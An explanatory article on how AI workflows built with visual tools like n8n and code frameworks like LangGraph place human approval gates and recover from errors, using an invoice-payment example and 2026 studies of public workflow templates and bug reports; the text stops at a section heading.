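# Human review and audit logging in AI workflows built with visual and code-based orchestration tools

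## Workflows, agents and the two meanings of "checkpoint"

An AI workflow is a series of connected steps that carries a task from a trigger, such as an incoming email, to a result, such as a paid bill. Language models perform some steps, ordinary programs perform others, and people may perform a few. Builders assemble these workflows with orchestration tools. In n8n, Dify or Flowise, they draw the steps as boxes and join them with lines, while in LangGraph they write the same structure as code. The finished workflows send messages, change records and spend money, often with nobody watching, so human review and audit logs serve as safeguards. In human review, a person examines the work before, during or after a run. An audit log is a protected record that other people can examine later to see who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority.

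### From a language model to a workflow

A language model takes in text and continues it with more text. It can write "pay this supplier 4,200 euros", but it needs a tool to make the payment. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a tool as functionality that a developer tells the model it can use, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund for a lost order. A tool call is model output that contains a tool's name and the values the tool needs. The application then runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model, which responds with a final answer or another tool call.

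Anthropic's *How tool use works* states plainly that the model itself executes nothing. The model emits a structured request, and other software carries it out. Ordinary code therefore always sits between a model's request to pay and the payment, and a developer can write that code to wait for a person. A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only once they are complete.

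A workflow connects such pieces. Each step is a node, and each connection that passes data or control from one step to another is an edge. Several nodes may also read and write the same data, called the shared state. The software that runs the workflow, called an orchestration framework, determines which step comes next, passes data between steps and handles errors. Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph*, point out that LangGraph is not a language model, a prompt library or a finished product. The developer still supplies the tools, prompts and business rules.

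n8n, the subject of Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, is an open-source visual builder that an organisation can run on its own servers. One of the public templates they describe fetches new Gmail messages every 15 minutes. A small model sorts them into categories such as high priority, inquiry and billing. A separate prompt for each category produces a reply, and the workflow saves that reply as a draft in the original thread. It sends nothing. Somebody has to open the draft and press send, so this modest template includes a human review, whether or not its maker thought of it that way.

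In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,803 public n8n templates and found a median of 17 nodes, with a median of eight steps along the longest single path. Of these templates, 51% contained at least one step that uses a model. Users chose to publish these templates, so they may differ from the workflows that companies run.

### An invoice in ten steps

A hypothetical company receives its suppliers' invoices by email and handles them with a ten-step workflow. That is a little longer than the median path in the n8n templates and well within the ordinary range.

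| Step | What happens | Correcting a mistake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the email | A model judges whether the message contains a bill | Run the step again |
| 2. Pick the attachment | A model chooses the invoice among the attached files | Run the step again |
| 3. Extract the fields | A model copies out supplier, amount, bank account and due date | Run the step again |
| 4. Match the supplier | A program looks the supplier up in the company's register | Run the step again |
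| 5. Match the purchase order | A program finds the order that the invoice belongs to | Run the step again |
| 6. Pay | A program sends a payment order to the bank | Ask the recipient to return the money |
| 7. Book the payment | A program writes the payment into the ledger | Add a correcting entry |
| 8. File the document | A program stores the invoice in the archive | Move the file |
| 9. Write to the supplier | A model drafts a payment notice and a program sends it | Send a second email |
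| 10. Update the cash report | A program adds the payment to the report | Correct the figure and tell its readers |

The first five steps only read and compare. Payment is the first external action, meaning a step with an effect outside the workflow, and it is the hardest to undo. Suppose the model wrongly picks last month's invoice from a message with two attachments. Someone who notices before the payment can rerun a few steps, but after the payment the money is in another firm's account and getting it back depends on that firm.

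The steps after the payment make a wrong payment harder to detect. The ledger, archive, letter and cash report all take their figures from the same extracted fields, so they agree with one another even when the payment is wrong. An accountant who compares the ledger with the cash report will find no discrepancy.

### Who sets the order of the steps

The invoice workflow matches the purchase order before paying on every run because its designer fixed that sequence. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow when models and tools follow code paths that a developer set in advance, and an agent when the model directs its own process and tool use. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, defines the two terms in almost the same way.

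An agent version of the invoice example would consist of a model, an instruction to deal with incoming bills, and tools for the mailbox, the supplier register, the purchase orders and the bank. The model might look up the supplier before opening the attachment. It might also skip the purchase order if the email sounds urgent. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems in which nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. Letting the model choose its own steps does not help much with paying invoices, because the company already knows the right order.

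The difference also affects where human approval can go. In the fixed version, the designer can require approval between the matching and payment steps. An agent has no fixed point between those steps, so the approval has to be attached to the payment tool and apply whenever the model calls it. Microsoft's Agent Framework documentation lists these as separate mechanisms, with explicit gates at defined points for workflows and per-tool approval for agents.

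In practice the two designs blend. Microsoft describes a spectrum from a single agent choosing every step to a pipeline with no model in it, and states that most production systems combine both, though it gives no figures. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems, all in production or pilot use, and found that 16 followed predefined workflows. One system, which prepares requests for insurance approval of medical treatment, always goes through coverage lookup, then a review of medical necessity, then risk identification, but the agent works on its own within each step. Only one of the 20 systems let its agent explore without such constraints, and it ran in a sandbox. In their wider survey, 68% of deployed systems executed ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

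Those data come from April to November 2025, and the researchers recruited many of the respondents through their professional networks. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the proportions may have changed, but the direction fits other accounts. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift towards what it calls controllable orchestration, in which developers specify the transitions between steps and models make the local decisions.

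Developers usually mix the designs by putting an agent node in a fixed workflow. Within that single step, a model chooses which tools to use and in what order. LangChain notes that a developer can call an agent from any LangGraph node, and Wu and colleagues found n8n's AI Agent node in 34% of the templates they analysed. In the invoice example, matching the supplier could become an agent node. The model would search the register, then old emails, then perhaps the web, until it found a match. The fixed workflow would then resume with the purchase order.

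### When a step finishes and is still wrong

An ordinary program step usually reports an error when it fails. If the supplier register is offline, the lookup returns an error, and the framework stops the run or follows an error route. A model step can also make a silent error, which is a wrong output that is in the right format and raises no error message, so the workflow continues with it. For example, the extraction step may read 4,200 as 42,000, and the payment step accepts it because it is a valid number in the amount field. Tang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an invoice workflow writes an incomplete amount into a database. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a model that writes a database query which runs without an error but groups the figures by the wrong key.

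*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one running personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a logging bug put an error page into a cache where a model expected news. The model turned the error text into an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Every test passed. A model can therefore turn an obvious error from an earlier step into a silent one. People discovered roughly 70% of the 22 failures by looking at the output. This figure needs some caution because Wu counted only incidents in which all automated indicators had shown no problem for a time, which partly explains the tests' poor showing, and because the system's own operators classified the incidents.

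Ordinary services can also return wrong results without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success code and a wrong result. Typically the service ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, and the worst count was 691 times too large. Model steps and program steps therefore differ in degree. A program tends to repeat its mistake when given the same input, which makes the mistake easier to find in testing. A model step, however, may extract 99 invoices correctly and then misread one that looks just like them.

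### Saved states and review checkpoints

"Checkpoint" has two largely unrelated meanings in this field. Framework developers use it to mean a saved state from which a run can resume. In LangChain's documentation, a checkpoint is a snapshot of the shared state that LangGraph takes automatically as a run moves from step to step. In the documentation's example, one run of a two-node workflow leaves four snapshots: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each node. None of these snapshots involves human review. By the same count, a run of the invoice workflow would leave twelve snapshots, and the supplier would be paid before anyone had looked at the bill.

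Writers on oversight, however, often use "checkpoint" to mean a point where a person examines the work. Anthropic, for example, describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints. "Review checkpoint" is the safer name for this meaning. Microsoft separates the two ideas in a single table, where human gates cover when to ask a person and checkpoints cover how to recover from a partial failure. Because the word is ambiguous, a software supplier can truthfully promise a checkpoint after every step without providing any human review.

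Restoring a saved state also does not undo what the workflow has already done in outside systems. LangChain warns that when a LangGraph user replays a run from an earlier snapshot, the later nodes execute again, including their calls to outside services. Returning to a snapshot from before the payment does not reverse it, and continuing from there sends a second payment unless the bank or the company's own code blocks duplicates.

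A workflow that has to wait for a person needs both kinds of checkpoint, saved state and human review. Pearson and colleagues built a small LangGraph workflow that answers policy questions, such as whether a company may dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. It drafts an answer, scores the risk as high and pauses for a reviewer. If the state isn't saved, the run cannot resume after the pause, and someone will soon notice. A missing review step is harder to notice because the run can still end with the status "completed", even when the reviewer would never have approved the decision.

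### Approving, reviewing later and sampling

Review checkpoints differ in what they can prevent. An approval gate blocks the next step until an authorised person agrees. In the invoice workflow, it belongs just before the payment, so that the reviewer can compare the extracted amount with the document before any money is sent. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues applies the same principle by having the agent recommend changes to a live system and engineers carry them out.

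Later review does not interrupt the run. An accountant might read through the week's payments every Friday, find a wrong one and start trying to recover the money. Sampling saves more labour because the reviewer examines only some of the runs. Reviewers can estimate from a random sample how often the workflow goes wrong, but sampling offers almost no protection to any particular payment.

Teams combine these. Pan and colleagues describe two teams that use a second model to score confidence in each output. Experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample can expose some wrong answers that the scoring model rated with high confidence, which experts would otherwise not see.

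Gates slow a workflow down, so builders don't put one everywhere. According to earlier research that Wu and colleagues summarise, frequent requests for confirmation interrupt the automation, while waiting until the end lets errors pile up and makes recovery harder. They also cite a study of software developers who rarely watched their coding agents at work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards. Reviewing afterwards suits code, which a developer can still change before anyone uses it, but it works badly for the invoice workflow because the bank already has the payment order when the run finishes.

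## How visual and code-based frameworks run a workflow

An approval gate protects a payment only if the run passes through the gate before sending the payment to the bank. Whether that happens depends on how the framework starts steps, passes data between them and joins branches. The tools differ on these points more than their similar diagrams suggest.

### One run from trigger to end

Every n8n workflow in regular use needs a trigger, a node that starts a run when something happens. n8n's *Work with nodes* separates triggers from actions, which process data or do something in an outside system. The trigger for the invoice workflow is new mail in the accounts mailbox. In version 3.0, the Gmail trigger picks up ten emails per check by default and leaves the rest for later checks, according to n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes*.

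The trigger passes its output to the next node as a list of items, one per email. That node runs and passes its results along the edge to the node after it. A node normally processes every item in the list, but with the Execute Once setting on, it processes only the first. If a builder forgets to turn the setting off after a test, the workflow will read only one invoice out of ten and raise no error.

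After the matching steps, a router sends invoices with a purchase order to payment and the rest to a clerk. In n8n, the designer adds an If or Switch node and fills in a condition. LangGraph uses a conditional edge, which Pearson and colleagues describe as a function that takes the shared state and returns the next step.

If the designer puts the supplier match and the purchase-order match on parallel branches, since neither needs the other's result, LangGraph runs them together. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) explains that LangGraph's engine works in rounds, with a barrier between one round and the next. In workflows created since version 1.0, n8n completes one branch before it starts another, beginning with the highest one on the canvas, according to its *Understand execution order* page. Older n8n workflows run the first node of each branch, then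 the second node of each, and so on.

Moving a box up the canvas can therefore change which step runs first. This is harmless if both branches are lookups, but it matters a good deal if one runs a fraud check and the other makes the payment. A designer in a hurry might well put those two steps on separate branches, because both need only the extracted fields.

When branches of a workflow rejoin, a step has to wait for all of them to finish. n8n has a Merge node for this, and so does UiPath, a commercial automation product with its own visual builder, whose Merge node passes data on when the last branch finishes. The node is easy to leave out. katekorneeva, a practitioner who blogs about n8n, describes a small workflow that should have reported whether it had found a country. Its final step ran twice, once for each branch, and the second result overwrote the first. The workflow always returned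 "false", even though every node on the canvas was green. An invoice workflow built the same way would send two payment orders.

The run ends when no step has anything left to process, which in the invoice workflow is after the cash report. It can also end early if an error stops it or it exceeds a time limit the builder set.

### The file behind the drawing

n8n's *Export and import* explains that the product saves workflows as JSON, a plain-text format made of names and values. In simplified form, the edge from the purchase-order match to the payment looks like this:

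```json
{
  "nodes": [
    {"name": "Match order", "type": "n8n-nodes-base.code"},
    {"name": "Pay", "type": "n8n-nodes-base.httpRequest",
     "retryOnFail": true}
  ],
  "connections": {
    "Match order": {"main": [[{"node": "Pay", "type": "main", "index": 0}]]}
  }
}
```

A LangGraph developer writes the same two steps and the same edge in Python:

```python
graph.add_node("match_order", match_order)
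graph.add_node("pay", pay)
graph.add_edge("match_order", "pay")
```

Chen and colleagues argue that the common frameworks all build the same kind of graph behind different interfaces. Microsoft's Agent Framework uses a chain of program calls, and Haystack, an open-source framework from deepset, uses a pipeline of components. Flowise and Langflow are visual builders that export JSON, as n8n does. The researchers support their argument with a working analyser that translates workflows from six frameworks, including these four and LangGraph, into one common form and applies the same checks to all of them. n8n is not among the six, but its exported JSON contains the same basic parts.

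A workflow's JSON file includes settings that the workflow image leaves out. In the Gmail template that Tang and colleagues use as their example, the 15-minute interval between mailbox checks appears in the JSON but not in the image. The JSON also shows whether a node has retries switched on, as the payment node above does. It doesn't show whether a fallback branch ever runs on realistic inputs, so Tang and colleagues treat it as evidence of how someone designed a workflow, not as proof that the workflow behaves correctly.

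Anyone who sends an exported workflow file to a reviewer should look through it first. Exports include the names of the stored logins the workflow uses, and some web-request nodes contain the authentication details themselves.

### A definition of the graph

Chen and colleagues define a workflow as a tuple, W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ). Each symbol corresponds to something in the invoice example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice workflow |
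|---|---|---|
| V | The set of steps | The ten steps, plus a start and an end |
| E | The set of edges, each with a starting step, a destination and a kind | (match order, pay, control) |
| Σ | The channels, which are named slots of shared state, each with a merge rule | amount, supplier, warnings |
| κ | A function that assigns each step one kind | κ(pay) = tool |
| λ | A function that assigns each step and each edge a set of labels | For "pay", the supplier is a mandatory input |

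Formally, E ⊆ V × V × Δ, where Δ is the set of edge kinds. A data edge carries a value, and a control edge starts the next step. A conditional edge starts the next step only when a router chooses that edge. A tool edge connects a tool to the step that may call it, a handoff edge passes control from one agent to another, and a subflow edge leads into a nested workflow.

The function κ: V → K assigns each step one of eight kinds: agent, tool, router, loop, human, subflow, start or end. If no step has the kind "human", a reader can easily tell from the file alone that the graph contains no place where a person approves anything.

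A separate function, λ: V ∪ E → 2^Λ, assigns labels to the workflow's boxes (V) and lines (E). Λ is the list of available labels, and 2^Λ is the set of all possible selections from it, including none. Labels record details that the boxes and lines cannot show. For example, in two workflows with identical diagrams, the payment step might require a supplier in one and accept a default value in the other, so only the first would stop when the supplier is missing.

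Chen and colleagues also attach an execution model to each workflow, because the same graph can behave differently on different engines. Besides the engines that work in rounds, they distinguish dataflow engines, group chats in which agents exchange messages, and engines that run an exported drawing. When a step that produces text feeds a step that expects a number, Haystack rejects the connection as incompatible before the workflow can run, whereas under the visual model the engine converts the value automatically and continues.

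### When two steps write to one field

Shared state causes problems that don't arise in a simple chain of steps. Suppose the two matching steps run in parallel and both write to a field called "warnings". The supplier match writes "bank account changed last week", and the purchase-order match writes "amount 3% above the order". The field's merge rule, which LangGraph developers call a reducer, determines what the field contains afterwards.

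If the rule keeps only the last value, one of the two warnings disappears, whereas a rule that appends each new value to a list keeps both. If a router is meant to send every invoice with a changed bank account to a person, the last-value rule can let this invoice go straight to payment even though the supplier match found the problem.

Chen and colleagues found this fault in an example workflow that NVIDIA shipped with its NeMo Agent Toolkit. The workflow summarises a batch of documents in parallel, and each parallel step wrote to the same "summaries" field, which had no merge rule. Either one summary overwrote another or the run aborted. The fault appeared only with batches large enough to produce simultaneous writes, so a test with a small batch would have passed. The maintainers added a merge rule after the researchers reported the fault.

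n8n's *Merge* explains that when the Merge node combines two items that have a field with the same name, it keeps the value from Input 2 by default. If the supplier branch delivers "status: blocked" on Input 1 and the order branch delivers "status: ok" on Input 2, the merged invoice has the status "ok". The builder can give priority to Input 1 or keep both values under numbered names. UiPath avoids this clash because later steps refer to each result by the name of the step that produced it.

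Merging can also lose whole records. When n8n combines two lists by a shared field, it keeps only matching items by default. An invoice from a supplier who is missing from the register would drop out of the run, and the company would find out when the supplier complained. Merge nodes created before version 1.95 also output a single item that reads "success: true" when a database-style query finds no rows. A later step that only checks whether it received something will treat that item as a match.

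### What the canvas shows of an agent node

n8n's *AI Agent* explains that an agent node needs a language model and at least one tool, which the designer connects to it on the canvas. UiPath works the same way, and its canvas also blocks connections of the wrong type, such as a tool plugged into the slot for background documents. In both products, the model still chooses among the connected tools during the run.

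The lines around an agent node therefore mean something different from other lines. Tang and colleagues distinguish ordinary connections, which show the order of steps, from connections to a model, tool or memory, which show how the designer has configured an AI component. For example, a line from "match order" to "pay" means that payment comes next, while a line between an agent and a payment tool means only that the agent could pay.

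If an agent node identifies the supplier, the model may query the register only once for one invoice. For the next, it may search the emails, then the web, then the register under two spellings of the company's name. n8n's *What agents do* notes that an agent runs several times in a single workflow run, for example once to call a tool and again to evaluate the answer. The canvas looks the same in both cases and shows neither the sequence of calls nor their arguments, such as the name the model entered in the register.

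Chen and colleagues compare this with older business-process software, in which the designer fixes the possible next steps and the conditions for leaving a loop. In a workflow with agents, the model's output may determine the next step at run time, and it may name a step that doesn't exist. A loop may end only when the model's output marks the result as satisfactory, so the designer has to set a maximum number of rounds. The designer controls tool calls by choosing which tools to connect and where to require approval.

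Control over an agent's tools is useful because a reviewer who sees only three lookup tools on an agent node knows that the model cannot pay anyone through them. But this is true only if the tools are narrow. n8n also lets a designer connect its general web-request node as a tool, and an agent that has suitable credentials and can choose any address could use that node to reach a bank. The tools' written descriptions matter too, and UiPath advises builders to tell the agent clearly what each tool is for. Changing one sentence in a description may change which tool the model picks, even if the connections on the canvas stay the same.

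### Reading, changing and testing a workflow

Visual builders open the work to people who don't write software. Tang and colleagues describe their users as non-experts. An accountant can follow an n8n diagram of the invoice workflow well enough to ask why nobody approves the payment, which few accountants could do from a Python file. For oversight, the best argument for visual tools seems to be that people who know the business process can take part in the review.

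A tidy diagram can still mislead reviewers. Tang and colleagues counted 142,181 nodes in 6,003 public n8n workflows, and 37,438 of them, about a quarter, were sticky notes and other elements that execute nothing. A note that reads "manager approves amounts over 5,000" does not enforce that approval. A single node may also contain a long script, so reviewers have to open the nodes or read the JSON to see what the workflow does.

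Developers can make code-based workflows easier to follow by arranging the files well. Pearson and colleagues put the graph in one file and the business logic in another, so that a reader can follow the routes without reading the calculations. They also suggest considering a separate node for any step that would be useful in an audit log, a retry rule or a dashboard. This rule works equally well in visual builders.

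Changes are easier to follow in code than in a visual workflow. A developer can keep a LangGraph workflow in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of text files, and a colleague can read each changed line before it goes into use. n8n also connects to Git, but the company warns users not to treat this as full version control. n8n has no built-in way to review and merge changes, so a team that wants to do this has to use the website that hosts its Git files. Loading a workflow from Git also overwrites any edits the user has not yet saved to Git.

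The classic version of n8n's Git feature is available only on the Business plan for self-hosted installations and on Enterprise plans, though n8n has since introduced a newer version. A change to only the coordinates in a workflow's JSON can reverse the order of two steps, because n8n runs branches in order of their position on the canvas. A reviewer might reasonably skip such a change as cosmetic.

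Both kinds of tool let a builder test parts of a workflow. In n8n, a user can run one node alone. Pearson and colleagues' LangGraph examples can run with prepared answers instead of a live model, which makes tests repeatable. With either method, the builder learns little about how a bank or a customer database will handle a real request. In a forum thread titled *How do you review n8n Enterprise workflows without a full staging environment?*, a user from an organisation with about 90 active builders asks how to review changes before they run in production when many of the outside services offer no test accounts. One forum post isn't evidence of how common this problem is, but a LangGraph team using the same services would also face it.

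A workflow's behaviour can also change when nobody edits it. n8n 3.0, in early access in November 2026, removes dozens of older nodes, and workflows that contain one of them fail when they run. Those failures are visible, but changes in behaviour are harder to spot. In earlier versions, the Always Output Data setting could start branches that a router had not chosen. Version 3.0 corrects this, so a workflow that relied on the extra branch will give different results. The new version also replaces several older types of agent with a single one. n8n provides a migration report that lists the affected workflows. Code-based frameworks change too. Chen and colleagues note that engine behaviour drifts between releases, so they tie each workflow in their test suite to a particular version.

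### What happens after a reported error

When a step returns an error, the framework can stop, try again or carry on. n8n lets users choose among these for each node, and UiPath's *Error handling* adds the option of using a preset replacement value. The right choice depends on the step, as a failed lookup in the supplier register shows.

| Setting | What the software does | After a failed supplier lookup |
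|---|---|---|
| Stop Workflow (n8n) | Halts the whole run | The company pays nothing until someone restarts the run |
| Continue (n8n) | Starts the next node with the last valid data | The run may pay a supplier that no step has checked |
| Continue, using error output (n8n) | Passes the error information to the next node | The designer can send the invoice to a clerk |
| Retry On Fail (n8n) | Runs the node again until it succeeds | No harm, since a lookup changes nothing |
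| Fallback value (UiPath) | Fills in a preset value | "Supplier unknown" is safe, "supplier approved" is not |

The payment step needs different treatment. Suppose the bank accepts a payment order but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. The node reports a failure even though the money has gone, and a retry pays the supplier again. UiPath therefore restricts retries to idempotent operations, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. For errors that need a person's attention, it recommends sending an alert and ending the run with the status "failed".

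n8n's page on nodes does not state which reaction to an error a new node starts with, so a reviewer has to open the settings of every node that matters. A separate setting for the whole workflow stores the data of each node as the run proceeds. With it, n8n can resume a run from the point where an error stopped it, at the price of some speed. How often builders touch any of these settings is a separate question, which the published workflows can answer.

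In LangGraph, developers can define how a workflow handles errors as part of the graph. Pearson and colleagues give the example of a workflow that answers questions such as "What is total revenue by region?" by generating a database query. If the query fails, the workflow saves the error message in the shared state and adds one to a counter. A conditional edge leads back to the model, which uses the error message to try again. The loop ends when a query works or the permitted attempts run out. If they run out, the run finishes as "failed". The developer has to plan this in advance, but a reviewer can then see in one place how many attempts the workflow allows and what happens after the last one.

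A similar loop in their document-search example guards against weak evidence. If the search finds nothing reliable, the workflow searches again a limited number of times and then fails instead of giving an unsupported answer. The n8n settings in the table react only when a node reports an error, but here the designer has made weak evidence a condition that the router can act on. The loop still depends on a grading step to detect weak evidence, and that step can be wrong.

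### Fixed graphs and cases nobody foresaw

A fixed graph helps with oversight because someone can read it before the first run, and the designer can insert a pause for human review at any edge. Pearson and colleagues recommend this structure when a process has to wait for approval, when failures need a repair route, or when a team must know afterwards which branch ran and why. They consider it unnecessary for a single prompt with one tool call, where it adds concepts to learn without making the product clearer.

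The disadvantage of a fixed workflow is that it can mishandle an input that fits none of its branches. A supplier might send a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, in the same layout as an invoice. If the designer didn't plan for credit notes, the workflow extracts the amount, finds the supplier and the purchase order, and pays the amount it should have deducted. An agent with a broad instruction might recognise the credit note and ask somebody about it, but it might also make a worse mistake that the fixed workflow could not have made. A cautious designer can add a branch for unusual documents, but has to write the test for "unusual" before seeing the cases.

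*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off from the agent side: workflows with a declared structure are easy to observe but adapt poorly while running, while unconstrained agents adapt well but make it hard to trace what happened or contain a failure. The paper also reports that when developers ask one agent to coordinate several others, that agent often does most of the reasoning itself and never produces a plan that other software could check and execute. The source for this claim is an online forum discussion, so the claim is better read as a common complaint than as a measured result.

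Their own framework, SemaClaw, combines the approaches. A language model first writes a graph of the tasks for a request and their dependencies, and an ordinary program then runs the tasks in the order the graph sets. The graph can suit a case that no designer foresaw, and a person could read it before it runs. But a reviewer can study a fixed workflow's graph once and then rely on it for thousands of runs. When every request gets a new graph, someone has to review each one or trust an untested plan.

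## Missing reviews and wiring mistakes in published workflows

Anyone can read a fixed workflow before it runs. In 2026, two research teams did this on a large scale, examining designs without running them. In June, Tang and colleagues checked whether 6,003 public n8n workflows had a person review the model's output before it reached the outside world. In November, Chen and colleagues published a study of 861 bug reports, most of them about steps that developers had connected or configured wrongly.

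### Tracing a path from the model to an action

Tang and colleagues kept n8n templates with at least one model component and at least two working steps, and removed duplicates. In each workflow, their program started at every model step and followed up to six edges forward to find a step that acts on an outside service, such as sending an email, posting a chat message or writing to a database. In the invoice workflow, the program would reach the payment three edges after the extraction step.

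The program also recorded what lay between the model step and the action on each path. A path is direct if the model step connects straight to the action, logic-mediated if it passes through at least one node that branches, parses or validates, and human-mediated if it passes through an approval step. The researchers gave each workflow a single label. A workflow was "human-gated" if it had at least one human-mediated path, "logic-gated" if it had no human-mediated paths but at least one logic-mediated path, and direct if all its paths were direct.

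| Between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow logic on at least one path, no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person on at least one path | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No model step found to start from | 372 | 6.20% |

The last two rows slightly dilute the result. Of the 4,268 workflows where the model's output does reach an external action, 3.9% have a person on at least one path.

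The logic-gated workflows are not necessarily safer than the direct ones, because a parser that only splits the model's text into fields also counts as logic.

### Testing the 2.78%

The labelling rule makes review look more common than it is. If a version of the invoice workflow required a manager's review before writing to the supplier but made payments without any review, it would still be labelled human-gated because one of its paths includes a person.

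Detection errs the other way, toward missing reviews. The program ignored words like "review" and "manual", which often describe the task, and required an approval node or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". It might therefore miss a node called "Ask Maria". The researchers checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had traced the paths correctly. But at the rate the program detected reviews, 200 workflows would include only about six with a review, which is too few to tell how many it misses. Even if it missed as many as it found, the share of workflows with a review would stay below 6%.

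The definition of an external action is also broad. The Gmail template that saves its replies as drafts probably counts as acting without a person, although Tang and colleagues write that a draft leaves control with the person. Many workflows also need no approval. The models' most common job was writing text, in 31% of the workflows, and nobody has to approve a summary that a builder sends to their own chat channel. So although approval steps are rare, the 2.78% figure doesn't measure how many workflows lack one they need.

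The finding is good evidence of what n8n users share with each other but weak evidence of what companies run, because many public templates are tutorials or demonstrations. A company may add an approval step after downloading one, or rely on a check outside the workflow, such as a second signature at the bank. But someone who copies a template without an approval step has to think of adding one.

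### An invoice template that checks the format

One of the 6,003 workflows, template 7773, does nearly the same job as the invoice example. It starts when someone uploads an invoice to Slack, a workplace chat service. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the file into text, and a Claude model picks out fields such as the supplier, the total and the amount due. A script then strips stray formatting from the model's answer, finds the JSON block and standardizes the numbers.

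Next, the workflow checks the uploaded invoices for duplicates and compares the rest with the records in a Notion database. A Switch node then routes each invoice based on the result of that comparison. In ambiguous cases, the workflow posts a message in Slack and waits until someone approves the invoice as paid, approves it as unpaid or archives it.

This careful workflow can still store a wrong amount. Suppose the OCR step reads 4,200 as 42,000. The model receives only the OCR text, not the page, and copies 42,000 exactly. The script accepts the output because it is valid JSON with a number in the amount field. The duplicate check finds nothing because no other invoice has the same details, and the case may not look ambiguous enough to send to a person.

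All of these checks compare the output with a format or other records, not with the invoice itself. Tang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest having a person or a second model make that comparison. A second model would need to see the page, because if it read the same OCR text, it would confirm the same wrong figure.

Template 7773 also shows how generous the labelling rule is. The template sends only ambiguous invoices to a person, but that one branch is enough to label the whole workflow human-gated, provided the program recognises the Slack step as an approval. Template 13849, a teaching example on human oversight, is much stricter. It sends everything the model writes to a person by Slack or email and publishes it only after approval. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager.

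### Error settings near the model

Builders pay more attention to steps that fail outright. Tang and colleagues found at least one of n8n's error settings in 1,829 workflows, or 30%. To check whether a setting was related to a model, their program traced the workflow backwards from it until it reached a model step, a tool or another error setting. It reached a model step first in only 684 workflows, 11% of the total.

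Most of these settings keep a run going. The researchers counted 2,608 uses of options that let a run continue after an error or take an error route, 1,854 retries, and 1,575 uses of Always Output Data, which makes a node produce output even when it has nothing to pass on. They found only 111 nodes that deliberately stop the run with an error and 100 that start a separate error workflow.

It seems too generous to count the Always Output Data setting as a safeguard, since it can let a run continue when missing data should have stopped it. Retries and error routes don't address silent errors.

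### What teams with live systems report

Teams that run agents for real users describe far more human involvement. In their summary, Pan and colleagues state that 74% of the deployed systems in their survey depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure is less firm than it sounds and measures something different from the n8n result, so the two don't flatly contradict each other.

The survey drew 306 responses, but only 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and 31 people answered the one about evaluation, so the 74% figure represents 23 respondents. The sample wasn't random, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could lie between about 57% and 86%.

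Respondents could also tick several methods, and 52% ticked a model as judge while 42% ticked fixed rules. The answers show that most teams use human evaluation, but not that they depend primarily on it. The finding that 68% of systems run for at most about ten steps before a person intervenes is based on somewhat more answers (60).

Human evaluation in this survey means experts, operators or users checking whether outputs are correct, some of them during development. An "intervention" may be just a user's next message. Neither is the same as requiring a person's approval before the workflow makes a payment.

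The interviews contain more detail about control over actions. Six teams let their agents read but not change anything. Teams with customer-facing systems described mandatory approval at critical steps. The interviewed teams have little in common with people who write n8n templates, though, since 17 of the 20 teams wrote their own orchestration code.

When Pan and colleagues include prototypes and research systems in their survey results, agents run for more steps before a person intervenes, and human evaluation is somewhat less common. Teams seem to involve people more as a system gets closer to real use. If n8n users do the same, the templates understate how much review the finished workflows have.

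### Six kinds of wiring mistake

A workflow can have a review step and still let work bypass it. Counting review steps won't reveal this, so someone has to check how the steps connect and what their settings do.

Chen and colleagues searched the public bug trackers of 13 open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Flowise and Microsoft's Agent Framework, but not n8n. They collected 861 reports and classed 783 as workflow bugs, meaning that the workflow's design caused the problem and the broken version differed visibly from the repaired one. They excluded installation faults and poor model answers. They derived six categories from 31 of the most discussed and varied reports.

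| Category | What goes wrong | Example in the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | A step can never start, or a loop has no way out | Two steps return the same invoice to each other forever |
| Broken data handoffs | A step passes on something the next step cannot use | Extraction delivers a sentence where payment expects a number |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a missing step, or a branch leads nowhere | Doubtful invoices go to "clerk_review", but the step's name is "review_clerk" |
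| Corrupted shared state | Steps overwrite each other's data or read it too early | The order match erases the warning about a changed bank account |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow lacks an input it needs | The supplier check starts without the supplier's name |
| Role and interrupt violations | A step has tools its role should not have, or a pause for a person comes at the wrong point | A manager approves the payment before any step has read the amount |

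About a quarter of the bugs are visible in the workflow diagram. The rest depend on details such as a field's merge rule or whether an input is mandatory, so a reviewer who studies only the diagram would miss most of the bugs. The share of bugs not visible in the diagram varies a lot between tools. It was 84% in Microsoft's framework and 51% in Haystack.

These are shares of reported bugs, so they depend on who files reports. Microsoft's framework alone accounts for 249 of the 861. A silent fault, such as a lost warning, may also go unreported because nobody notices it.

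### The loop behind a $47,000 bill

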